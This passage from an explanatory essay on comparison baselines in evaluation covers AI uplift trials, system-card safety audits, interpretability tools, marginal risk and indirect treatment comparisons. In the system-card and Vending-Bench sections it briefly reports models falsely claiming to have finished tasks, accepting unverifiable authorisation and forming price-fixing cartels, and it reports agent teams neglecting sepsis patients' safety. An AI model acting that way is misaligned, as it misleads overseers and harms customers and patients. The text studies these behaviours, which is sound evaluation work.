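With so few successes, the result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming AI would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes that ratio, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect as large as the one it was designed to find. The trial does make a large absolute gain much less likely, because very few people succeeded with or without AI.

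An analysis the researchers added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage or none.

The internet was a strong baseline here. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because video is a good way to learn manual skills. The same models might have shown a much larger uplift over a control arm with only textbooks.

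Other trials have produced very different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists earlier studies. One compared 15 small teams with and without AI, all with web access, and found no significant uplift. Another found that AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer.

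The difference between 4.16 and 1.4 probably comes more from the tasks than from the control arms. On a computer, a novice can often submit a model's answer unchanged, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the work by hand. Either ratio would be easier to interpret alongside the control group's success rate. A ratio of 4 could mean that AI raised success from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, and those results call for very different responses.

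The laboratory result is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that current models give novices little help, although its careful control arm is still a good example for new trials.

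### When ordinary tools include AI

METR let programmers in the no-AI arm use search engines that sometimes rely on AI, because those were part of their normal work. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in web search to get a control arm with no help from language models. METR's choice suits an employer who wants to know what a coding assistant would add to existing tools, while the stricter choice suits a government that wants to know how much language models as a whole have increased a danger.

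The difference between a control arm that uses ordinary tools and one with all AI removed grows as companies build AI into search engines, word processors and code editors. The ordinary-tools arm gets stronger every year, so the measured uplift from the same product falls even if the product is as useful as ever. The no-AI arm stays closer to the original comparison, but it looks less and less like how people actually work. It may also weaken if people lose practice at working without AI. One of METR's programmers compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

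Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw risks both in keeping an old baseline and in updating it. A comparison with an outdated baseline may no longer describe a choice that anyone faces. If researchers keep updating the baseline, they may miss a large change that happens in small steps, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose one model makes people 1.2 times as successful as they are without AI, and each of the next four models improves on the previous one by the same factor. A trial comparing a new model with the previous one would typically find a modest gain, and a small trial might find no statistically significant gain. But people with the fifth model would be about 2.5 times as successful as people without AI.

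Changing the baseline can also make a model look less dangerous without changing what it can do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its smaller model, Sonnet 4. If both ratios used the same controls, Opus 4 would have a ratio of about 1.5 against people who already had Sonnet 4. That lower ratio is the right one for deciding whether to release Opus 4 when Sonnet 4 is already available, but not for judging how much easier AI has made the task overall.

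A trial with three arms could answer both questions by giving one group no AI, another the AI that people already have, and a third the new model. It would need about 50% more people than a two-arm trial with groups of the same size, and more still to detect the small difference between the two AI arms. The interviewees suggested a less demanding option, in which researchers in each field agree on a few standard sets of tools for control groups so that trials in different years at least share a reference point.

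Both the users' skill and the AI model can change during a trial. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and considerably more after six months of practice. Another found that a model refused more requests after an unannounced update, and said that a three-month trial could end up "comparing apples and oranges". In the biology trial, people in the AI arm got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. An uplift figure should therefore be reported with the dates and model versions for the AI arm, as well as a list of what the controls could use.

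These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and only one of the 16 people worked at an AI company. Companies have an opportunity that most academics lack, because they often release a product to some customers before others. If the order is unrelated to who would benefit most, the customers still waiting can serve as a control group. Like the young adults in the Danish therapy trial, they would have had to wait anyway. They also keep whatever AI they already use, so the comparison measures what the new product adds to the tools they already have.

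## Baselines in claims about AI safety

When companies argue that a model is safe enough to release, they may compare it with their previous model, with other models of similar ability, or with whatever people can already get elsewhere. The choice of baseline can determine whether the same model looks safer or more dangerous.

### Safer than which earlier model?

AI developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) includes an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that the new model behaved better or worse than its predecessor, depending on which predecessor it chose.

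The overall result also combines changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The worse results matter most to a company that offers the model to the public, and the improvements matter most to one that uses it to write its own software.

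Readers learn little from a relative change unless they also see the rates it compares. In each row of this invented example, a developer could announce that bad behaviour had halved.

| Old model's rate | New model's rate | Relative fall | Fewer incidents per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 1 |

The new model in the first row is still unfit for most work. In the last row, a test of 10,000 tasks would find about two incidents with the old model and one with the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. If customers also give the new model three times as many tasks, total incidents will rise by 50% even though the rate per task has halved.

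NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports on tests by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That is more than twice as often, but with so few runs a standard exact test gives p = 0.10. The rates are more worrying than the difference between the models, since even Opus 4.8 fixed prices in a third of its runs.

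The choice of predecessor matters here as well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as an improvement on several earlier Claude models, and Fable 5 as a partial step back towards them. A comparison that skipped Opus 4.8 could have missed the deterioration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The absolute rating alone would hide the increase, which would sound alarming if reported without that rating.

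Risk can rise even when the rate of misbehavior falls sharply, if the remaining incidents are more serious. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses Anthropic's position that an earlier Mythos model was its best-aligned so far and also posed its greatest alignment risk. The model rarely misbehaved, but it was capable enough to do more damage when it did. If a new model misbehaves half as often and each incident does four times the harm, the expected harm doubles.

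Safety scores, like ability scores, are comparable only if the test conditions match, including how well the audit detects misbehaviour. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 4% of tasks and the audit catches half the cases, for a measured rate of 2%. If the new model misbehaves in only 3% of tasks but a better audit catches 80% of cases, its measured rate is 2.4%, so the safer model looks worse. If the audit instead became easier to pass, a developer could report progress that had not happened. A system card should therefore state whether the company reran its older models on the current audit or copied their old scores.

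Rerunning the audits doesn't fully solve the problem, because the comparison will still omit any behaviour they miss in both models. Anthropic has acknowledged that finding the most concerning behaviours before release is still difficult.

### Do tools for reading a model beat simpler ones?

Developers would also like to check for dangerous behaviour by looking inside a model. At each word, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features", chosen from many thousands, and then to rebuild the original list from them. They can label a feature, for example as "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it. If the label is right, they can detect the concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model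 towards the concept by turning the feature up.

Anthropic's demonstration of a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge showed that steering could work. But it didn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the best way to produce this behavior, since a simple prompt can also make a chatbot keep mentioning a bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts with two small open models from Google. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. For detection, the score was the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing gets 0.5.

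| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, or asking a model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |
| SAE, using the feature's existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, choosing the feature with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

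Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were much worse than prompting at steering. At detection, a program that only counted words beat an SAE feature chosen by its existing label. However, most of the rival methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. When the researchers used the same examples to choose the SAE feature, its detection score rose to 0.917, about level with word counts. Much of the gap in detection therefore came from poor labels. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, though the researchers acknowledge that shallow labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results. The word-count score may also be too high, because a language model wrote the test texts and may have used predictable wording.

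*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a researcher's choice of five ordinary kinds of classifier improved detection on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising a happy tweet or a front-page headline. Under normal conditions, average performance fell slightly. SAEs also brought no overall benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

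The study also shows how an uneven comparison can create an apparent advantage. SAEs did better than ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the activations at the last word of a text. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAEs could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the classifiers could use it too. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset, against a baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

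Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Classifiers built on about 20 SAE features did clearly worse on those requests, and further training of the SAEs closed only about half of the gap. The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the team had used SAEs to find and remove misleading formatting differences from the data. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but did not call SAEs useless.

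In reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. A prompt needs the concept's name and a probe needs labelled examples, but an SAE can list concepts nobody thought to look for. It might reveal what a model represents while planning the next line of a poem, or an unexpected concept that biases its decisions.

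Discovering unknown problems is a good reason to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but claims about discovery need a baseline too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to discover that many sentences in a grammar dataset had the wrong labels, and that human and AI texts in another dataset tended to end in different characters. They then found that an ordinary classifier could reveal both problems, but by then they knew what to look for, so its success was partly due to hindsight. A fairer test would give two teams the same unfamiliar dataset or model, let only one team use SAEs, and count the real problems each team found.

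In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. On several of the sites' topics, SAE steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score, though it still fell short of prompting. But LoRA's score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier, so LoRA might have done better on them too. The study shows that earlier tests underestimated SAEs, but not that SAEs match LoRA.

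Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It is unfair if the question is whether SAE features correspond to anything real inside the model. But if the goal is to control a model's behaviour, prompting belongs in the comparison because it is easy to do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a floor baseline. They compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs trained while one part stayed at or near its random starting values.

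| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels describe the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a partly random SAE does almost as well, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. However, the baselines' other parts still learned from data. In one version, training could also turn each feature's direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a lot of room in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions.

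A separate test on artificial data avoids that objection, because the researchers knew the true features. In the more realistic version, three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, although those three designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Developers who claim that an SAE can find hidden deception in a model should show that it beats both a partly random SAE and a linear probe.

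### Safety scores that rise with ability

A new model can score higher on a safety test simply because it is better at tests in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might happen. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

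| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
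| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of two US college admission exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA scores were therefore about as closely correlated with general ability as these two exams are with each other. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score means less flattery, more capable models scored lower.

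How closely a safety score tracks a model's accuracy can depend as much on the score's formula as on what it is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which includes only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" on the Brier score just by building a model that answers more questions correctly.

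Comparing a new model with others of equal ability avoids inflating claims about its safety. Suppose an older model scores 60 on a safety test and the new one scores 75, but other models as able as the new one average 72. Greater ability would predict 12 points of the 15-point gain, leaving 3 that may reflect something special about the new model.

This adjustment can also subtract real safety gains. Developers may give their most capable models the most safety training, so the average of 72 could partly reflect safety work that every company does. And if a model is less likely to give dangerous medical advice because it knows more medicine, its users are still safer. A high correlation undermines only the claim that a particular safety method caused the improvement.

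The 2024 correlations also came from models that ranged from very small to fairly large. Customers usually choose between models that are much closer in ability, so other differences between them may matter more.

More recent tests show no consistent relationship between ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 in its first 21 models, 0.07 in 19 added later, and −0.16 in all 40, so the result depended on which models were included. Among models with ability scores of about 0.8, safety scores were 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Comparing models of similar ability gives much better evidence of differences in safety than comparing a strong model with a weak one.

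In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that more capable models tended to plan more safely. However, it left out runs that the agent failed to carry out, so each model's safety score covers a different set of runs. Developers have to measure how a new safety test relates to ability on current models, because they can't assume that it is independent of ability or that it tracks ability.

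### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

When developers decide what safeguards a model needs, they often consider its marginal risk, as in the biology trials described earlier. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this approach generally sensible.

Companies use the idea in the safety frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger protection. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains that frameworks are most valuable for risks where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The Forum's biological threshold, described in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), depends on whether a model significantly helps non-experts create biological threats compared with "other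 baseline resources".

Those resources could mean the internet as it was before modern chatbots, or they could include every model already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which they meant. The choice becomes more important with every release. Suppose ten models come out in turn, and each raises the risk of some kind of disaster by 4% over the level before it:

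total rise = 1.04^10 − 1 = 48%

| Release | Rise over the previous release | Rise since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 3rd | 4% | 12% |
| 5th | 4% | 22% |
| 10th | 4% | 48% |

Suppose each release raises risk by 4% over the previous one, and a framework requires stronger safeguards when risk rises by 10%. A company that uses the latest release as its baseline will never have to strengthen its safeguards. If it measured from the risk before the first model, it would have to do so at the third release. The increases also grow in absolute terms. If 100 incidents were expected before the first model, that model would add 4 and the tenth would add nearly 6.

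The case for marginal risk is that it isolates what a decision changes. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only those 6 incidents, because the other 42 come from models already released. If the tenth model would also help doctors and researchers, blocking it because of the full 48% would give up those benefits without undoing the earlier releases. The 48% is still the right figure for judging whether AI has become too dangerous overall.

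Some companies go further and compare themselves with rivals. GovAI reports that these companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that people who want to do harm would use the competitor's model instead.

Measuring a model's risk against a baseline that includes rival models can leave a danger uncounted. Suppose two companies have equivalent models. Releasing either without safeguards would raise the risk by 20%, and releasing the second as well would add nothing. Once both are out, each company can correctly say that its own model adds no risk given the other, so the marginal risks add up to zero even though the two releases together raised the risk by 20%. If one company later strengthens its safeguards, the other's model becomes the remaining source of danger. A decision that relied on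 a rival's weak safeguards therefore needs to be reassessed whenever those safeguards change.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that normalizing decisions based on marginal risk undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build models with unacceptable risks at all. It adds that with only about three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If AI from all of them carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, an equal share would be between 0.5% and 1.7%, which is still too high to be reassuring. The calculation is rough because risks may not divide equally, as the example of the two companies shows, but it is a good reason not to assume that a marginal risk must be small.

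A safety framework needs to compare each release with both what is available now and what was available at a fixed date, because neither baseline is enough alone. A company can set a limit for each comparison. The fixed-date comparison is harder to make because, as in uplift trials, people without AI become less typical every year.

### One agent as the baseline for a team

Most safety tests examine one model working alone, but companies increasingly have several AI agents share a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer built one part of a program.

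In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

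The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

With Mythos Preview, a 59-point gap means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. A safety test of the single agent would not have revealed this, and neither would a test of a Mythos Preview team on the news task, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model.

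Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it, because each was responsible for only one part. These three behaviours explained 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. That figure may be too high because the language model that looked for the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. The same behaviours explained the gap on the news task much less well.

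Group chats and ordinary peer reviews among the agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. To check whether the extra safety wording alone explained the improvement, the researchers also tested a single agent with instructions that emphasised safety.

The researchers tested only Claude models, and they chose these two tasks because earlier work had already found a gap in both, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to AI teams in general. A company that plans to use an AI team needs to test it on the company's own kind of task, with the roles and instructions the team will have in use.

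## How a reviewer can discount a claim for its baseline

A company that wants to use a team of AI agents may find safety tests only of single agents. A health service that already treats depression may have to judge a new app by a trial against a waitlist. In both cases, nobody has published the comparison that the decision needs. A reviewer can often still estimate how much of the reported advantage would survive it, in four steps:

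1. Restate the claim with the comparator that produced it.
2. Name the comparator that the conclusion needs.
3. Look for evidence on how far apart the two comparators are.
4. Adjust the figure if that evidence is good, give a range if it is partial, and reword the claim if there is none.

Suppose a trial of a new therapy app, with about 70 people in each arm, finds an effect on depression of d = 0.80 (0.45 to 1.15) against a waitlist. The developer tells the health service that the app would improve on the care its patients get now. But the trial measured the app against waiting, and found that it reduced symptoms by 0.80 standard deviations more. To compare the app with usual care, the reviewer has to find out how much better people do in usual care than on a waitlist.

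### Which comparator the conclusion needs

The second step determines whether to discount the claim at all. Two groups of researchers disagreed about this step and so reached very different figures from the same depression trials. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that patients recovered about as often without psychotherapy as with it. Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018), in *Was Eysenck right after all?*, left out the waitlist trials, made two other corrections and found an effect of 0.31. They concluded that therapy might conceivably do no better than spontaneous recovery.

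Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *Is psychotherapy effective?*, replied that Eysenck had asked how psychotherapy compares with no treatment, and that a waitlist is the closest ethical approximation to no treatment. In their own analysis of the data, they found an effect of about 0.70 against waitlists and 0.31 against care as usual.

Munder and colleagues are right about the question. Usual care in some of these trials included antidepressants or even psychotherapy, so a small advantage over it is poor evidence about whether therapy beats nothing. The 0.31 figure is relevant to a health service that already provides such care, while a figure nearer 0.70 is relevant to a person who would otherwise get no help, unless waiting is worse than no treatment, which is still unsettled. A reviewer should therefore discount a claim when its comparator differs from the trial's, not merely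 because the result came from a waitlist trial.

### Estimating the missing comparison

An indirect comparison estimates the effect of A against C from two other effects that share a comparator, B:

effect(A vs C) = effect(A vs B) − effect(C vs B)

Here A is the app, B is the waitlist and C is care as usual. The review *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* traces this method to a 1997 paper by Bucher and colleagues and calls it the earliest and simplest of its kind. Each effect on the right-hand side is a difference between randomised groups, so the subtraction keeps much of randomisation's protection.

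For the second effect, Cuijpers and colleagues cite a large network meta-analysis of depression treatments, in which people in usual care did better than people on a waitlist by 0.29 (0.14 to 0.45). The app's estimated advantage over usual care is therefore 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51.

*Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* explains that the variance of an indirect estimate is the sum of the variances of the two estimates it is calculated from. A reviewer can get each of those variances from a 95% interval by dividing half the interval's width by 1.96, which gives the standard error, and squaring the result.

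| Comparison | Effect | Standard error | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App against waitlist | 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.032 | 0.45 to 1.15 |
| Care as usual against waitlist | 0.29 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.14 to 0.45 |
| App against care as usual | 0.51 | 0.195 | 0.038 | 0.13 to 0.89 |

The app probably beats usual care, but by about a third less than the trial's headline figure. The lower end of the interval is below 0.24, the proposed threshold for a difference that matters to patients, so the developer cannot promise a worthwhile benefit.

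The interval barely widened because the figure for usual care comes from a large body of trials. If that figure had been as uncertain as the app's own result, the interval would have run from 0.01 to 1.01. Longer chains of comparisons add more uncertainty, because a reviewer who compares A with D through B and C has to add a third variance. *Assessing the comparative effects of interventions in COPD*, a tutorial for clinicians, warns that many such steps make an estimate increasingly uncertain.

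In the three-arm trial, ChatMind beat no intervention by 0.47 and ChatGPT did so by 0.44. The formula therefore gives ChatMind a lead of 0.03 over ChatGPT, the same as the direct comparison. This confirms only the subtraction, because all the figures come from the same people.

In that trial, adding the variances would give an interval from −0.50 to 0.56, wider than the published −0.39 to 0.46, because both effects rely on the same untreated group. If that group happened to do unusually badly, both effects would be too large, and the errors would mostly cancel in the difference between them. Adding the variances is correct only when the two effects come from separate groups of people.

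For ratios, such as those in uplift trials, the reviewer divides instead of subtracting, and the variances add on a logarithmic scale.

### When the subtraction misleads

The interval of 0.13 to 0.89 covers only chance variation, and it holds only if the 0.29 from other trials applies to this app's patients. *The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* gives three conditions for a valid indirect comparison. The shared comparator must be similar in both sets of trials, the patients must be alike in anything that changes how well the treatments work, and the measure of effect must not become distorted when two treatments are compared through a third. The first condition can fail even when the comparators have the same name, since a four-week wait for an app and a year's wait for a therapist are both called waitlists.

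Differences between patients are harder to spot. Munder and colleagues found them in the best-known evidence that waiting is worse than no treatment, which compares the two indirectly through cognitive behavioural therapy. The no-treatment figure came from only six trials, and none of their participants were seeking treatment for depression. Researchers had selected them from among students or found them by screening the public. The waitlist trials included people who had come for help. One of the six no-treatment trials supplied more than half of the participants in those six, and its treatments had an effect of only 0.17.

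Suppose therapy beats waiting by 0.8 among people who seek help, and beats no treatment by 0.2 among students who do not. Subtracting the second number from the first makes no treatment look 0.6 better than waiting, even if the two controls are equally good for any given person, because the two groups of patients differ. No trial in that analysis had compared the two controls directly, so nobody could check the result.

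Trials can also measure outcomes differently. *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* lists the method of measurement among the things that can distort an indirect comparison. Effect sizes hide such differences because they have no units. If the app trial measured symptoms after four weeks and the other trials after three months, four weeks may be too short for usual care to produce the full difference seen in the other trials.

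The gap may also come from trials of the wrong kind of treatment. Cuijpers and colleagues' own comparison of waitlist and usual-care trials, which gave a similar gap of 0.32, excluded all treatments without human support. This could matter even though the therapy drops out when the formula subtracts one control from another. People who volunteer online for an unsupported app may not be seeing a doctor, so their "care as usual" could be close to nothing. The gap would then be near zero, and most of the 0.80 would remain.

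Borrowing the therapy's result as well as the gap would be a worse mistake. Cuijpers and Karyotaki (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression*, report effect sizes of 0.47 to 0.72 against usual care for formats with human support, such as group sessions and guided self-help. Self-help without support was significantly less effective, although among people with milder depression it did about as well as guided programmes. An app's developer can't assume that the app will be as effective as supported treatments.

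A reviewer can widen the interval to allow for such doubts. Suppose the gap between waiting and usual care varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.2. That adds 0.04 to the variance, more than the app trial contributes, and the interval becomes −0.04 to 1.06. The best estimate is still 0.51, but the interval now includes zero, so the app may be no better than the care in this town. The 0.2 is a guess, so the reviewer should say so and also show the result without it.

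Some claims have no shared comparator, such as the comparison of Therabot with outpatient therapy when it relies on how much each group's scores fell. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* calls these claims "unanchored" and notes that they need much stronger assumptions. Any difference between the groups in who took part, how ill they were or how fast they would have recovered without treatment becomes part of the estimated effect, so the subtraction above does not make such claims credible.

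### Why discounts overlap

After discounting a claim for its waitlist baseline, a reviewer may want to discount it further for flaws in the trials and for unpublished failures. Adding these discounts together usually removes too much, because the same trials tend to have several of the problems.

| Kind of trial | Number | Effect in each |
|---|---|---|
| Care as usual, low risk of bias | 4 | 0.4 |
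| Waitlist, low risk of bias | 1 | 0.6 |
| Care as usual, high risk of bias | 1 | 0.6 |
| Waitlist, high risk of bias | 4 | 0.8 |

The trials average 0.60. Excluding either the waitlist trials or the high-risk trials lowers the average to 0.44, a discount of 0.16. A reviewer who subtracts 0.16 for each problem gets 0.28, but the four trials with neither problem average 0.40. The second subtraction mostly repeats the first, because most of the waitlist trials were also high-risk.

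Adding up separate corrections also clearly discounts too much in the published analyses of depression therapy. In the 2024 data, the average effect was 0.77. It was 0.63 in the usual-care trials alone, 0.62 in the trials at low risk of bias, and 0.43 after an adjustment for publication bias. Subtracting all three differences from 0.77 would leave 0.14, a cut of more than 80%. When Cuijpers and colleagues dealt with the three problems together in 2018, the effect in Western countries fell from 0.63 to 0.31, a cut of about half. The two papers cover somewhat different trials, so the comparison is only approximate.

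For the app, a reviewer who subtracts 0.29 for the waitlist should not also halve the remainder to 0.25 on the grounds that effects halved in the 2018 analysis, because that would count the waitlist twice. A publication-bias correction is also based on a collection of trials, so it may not fit a single one. The app's result needs no such correction if the developer registered one trial in advance and would have published it whatever it found, but it needs a large discount, regardless of the comparator, if the developer ran four trials and published the best.

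Reviewers should choose their discounts before they see the resulting figure. Plessen and colleagues ran every meta-analysis of depression therapy that they considered defensible and got average effects from −0.66 to 2.51. The extremes mostly came from small sets of trials, and half of the results were between 0.42 and 0.71. Even within that narrower range, a sceptic and an enthusiast could each find the answer they wanted.

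### When nothing links the two comparators

Often no one has published a gap that the reviewer can subtract. The best remedy is then to run the missing baseline, which often takes little work when the comparator is a simple program or the developer's own previous model. Comparisons with people take more work, and a few are impractical. For example, export rules restrict who may see the questions in some biological tests.

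When nobody can run the baseline, a reviewer may still be able to estimate a range. The contractors METR timed on its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. So if an AI agent completes a task that takes a contractor five hours, it may have done what a maintainer could do in 17 minutes to an hour.

Suppose the maintainer needs 30 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work. The agent then saves 30 minutes at one end of the range and wastes 13 minutes at the other. Comparison with the contractor's five hours made the agent look very useful, but we don't know whether it would save the maintainer any time, and averaging the two ends would hide that uncertainty. The range is also based on a small number of tasks in one repository, so a different project could fall outside it.

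A reviewer can also ask how good the missing comparator would have to be to overturn the claim. For the app, usual care would have to beat waiting by 0.56 to bring the advantage down to the 0.24 threshold. Estimates of that difference are smaller: 0.29 in the network meta-analysis, 0.32 in the 2024 comparison, and about 0.39 from subtracting Munder and colleagues' two figures. The app's advantage over usual care would then be 0.51, 0.48 or 0.41. All three are above the threshold, so the claim that the app beats average usual care looks fairly safe as a best estimate, though an unusually good local service could still do as well as the app.

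If neither a baseline nor a range is available, the wording has to shrink to fit the comparison that somebody did make.

| Claim | Comparator behind it | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The app treats depression | Waitlist | Symptoms fell more with the app than during eight weeks of waiting |
| The system outperforms doctors | Generalists without reference works | The system named the diagnosis more often than generalists working from memory |
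| The new model is safer | The previous model in one audit | The new model misbehaved less often than the previous one in this audit |
| The agent does five hours of work | Contractors new to the code | The agent finished a task that takes a skilled newcomer about five hours |

The longer sentences are less exciting, but each would still be true if the missing comparison turned out badly.

### Why there is no standard percentage

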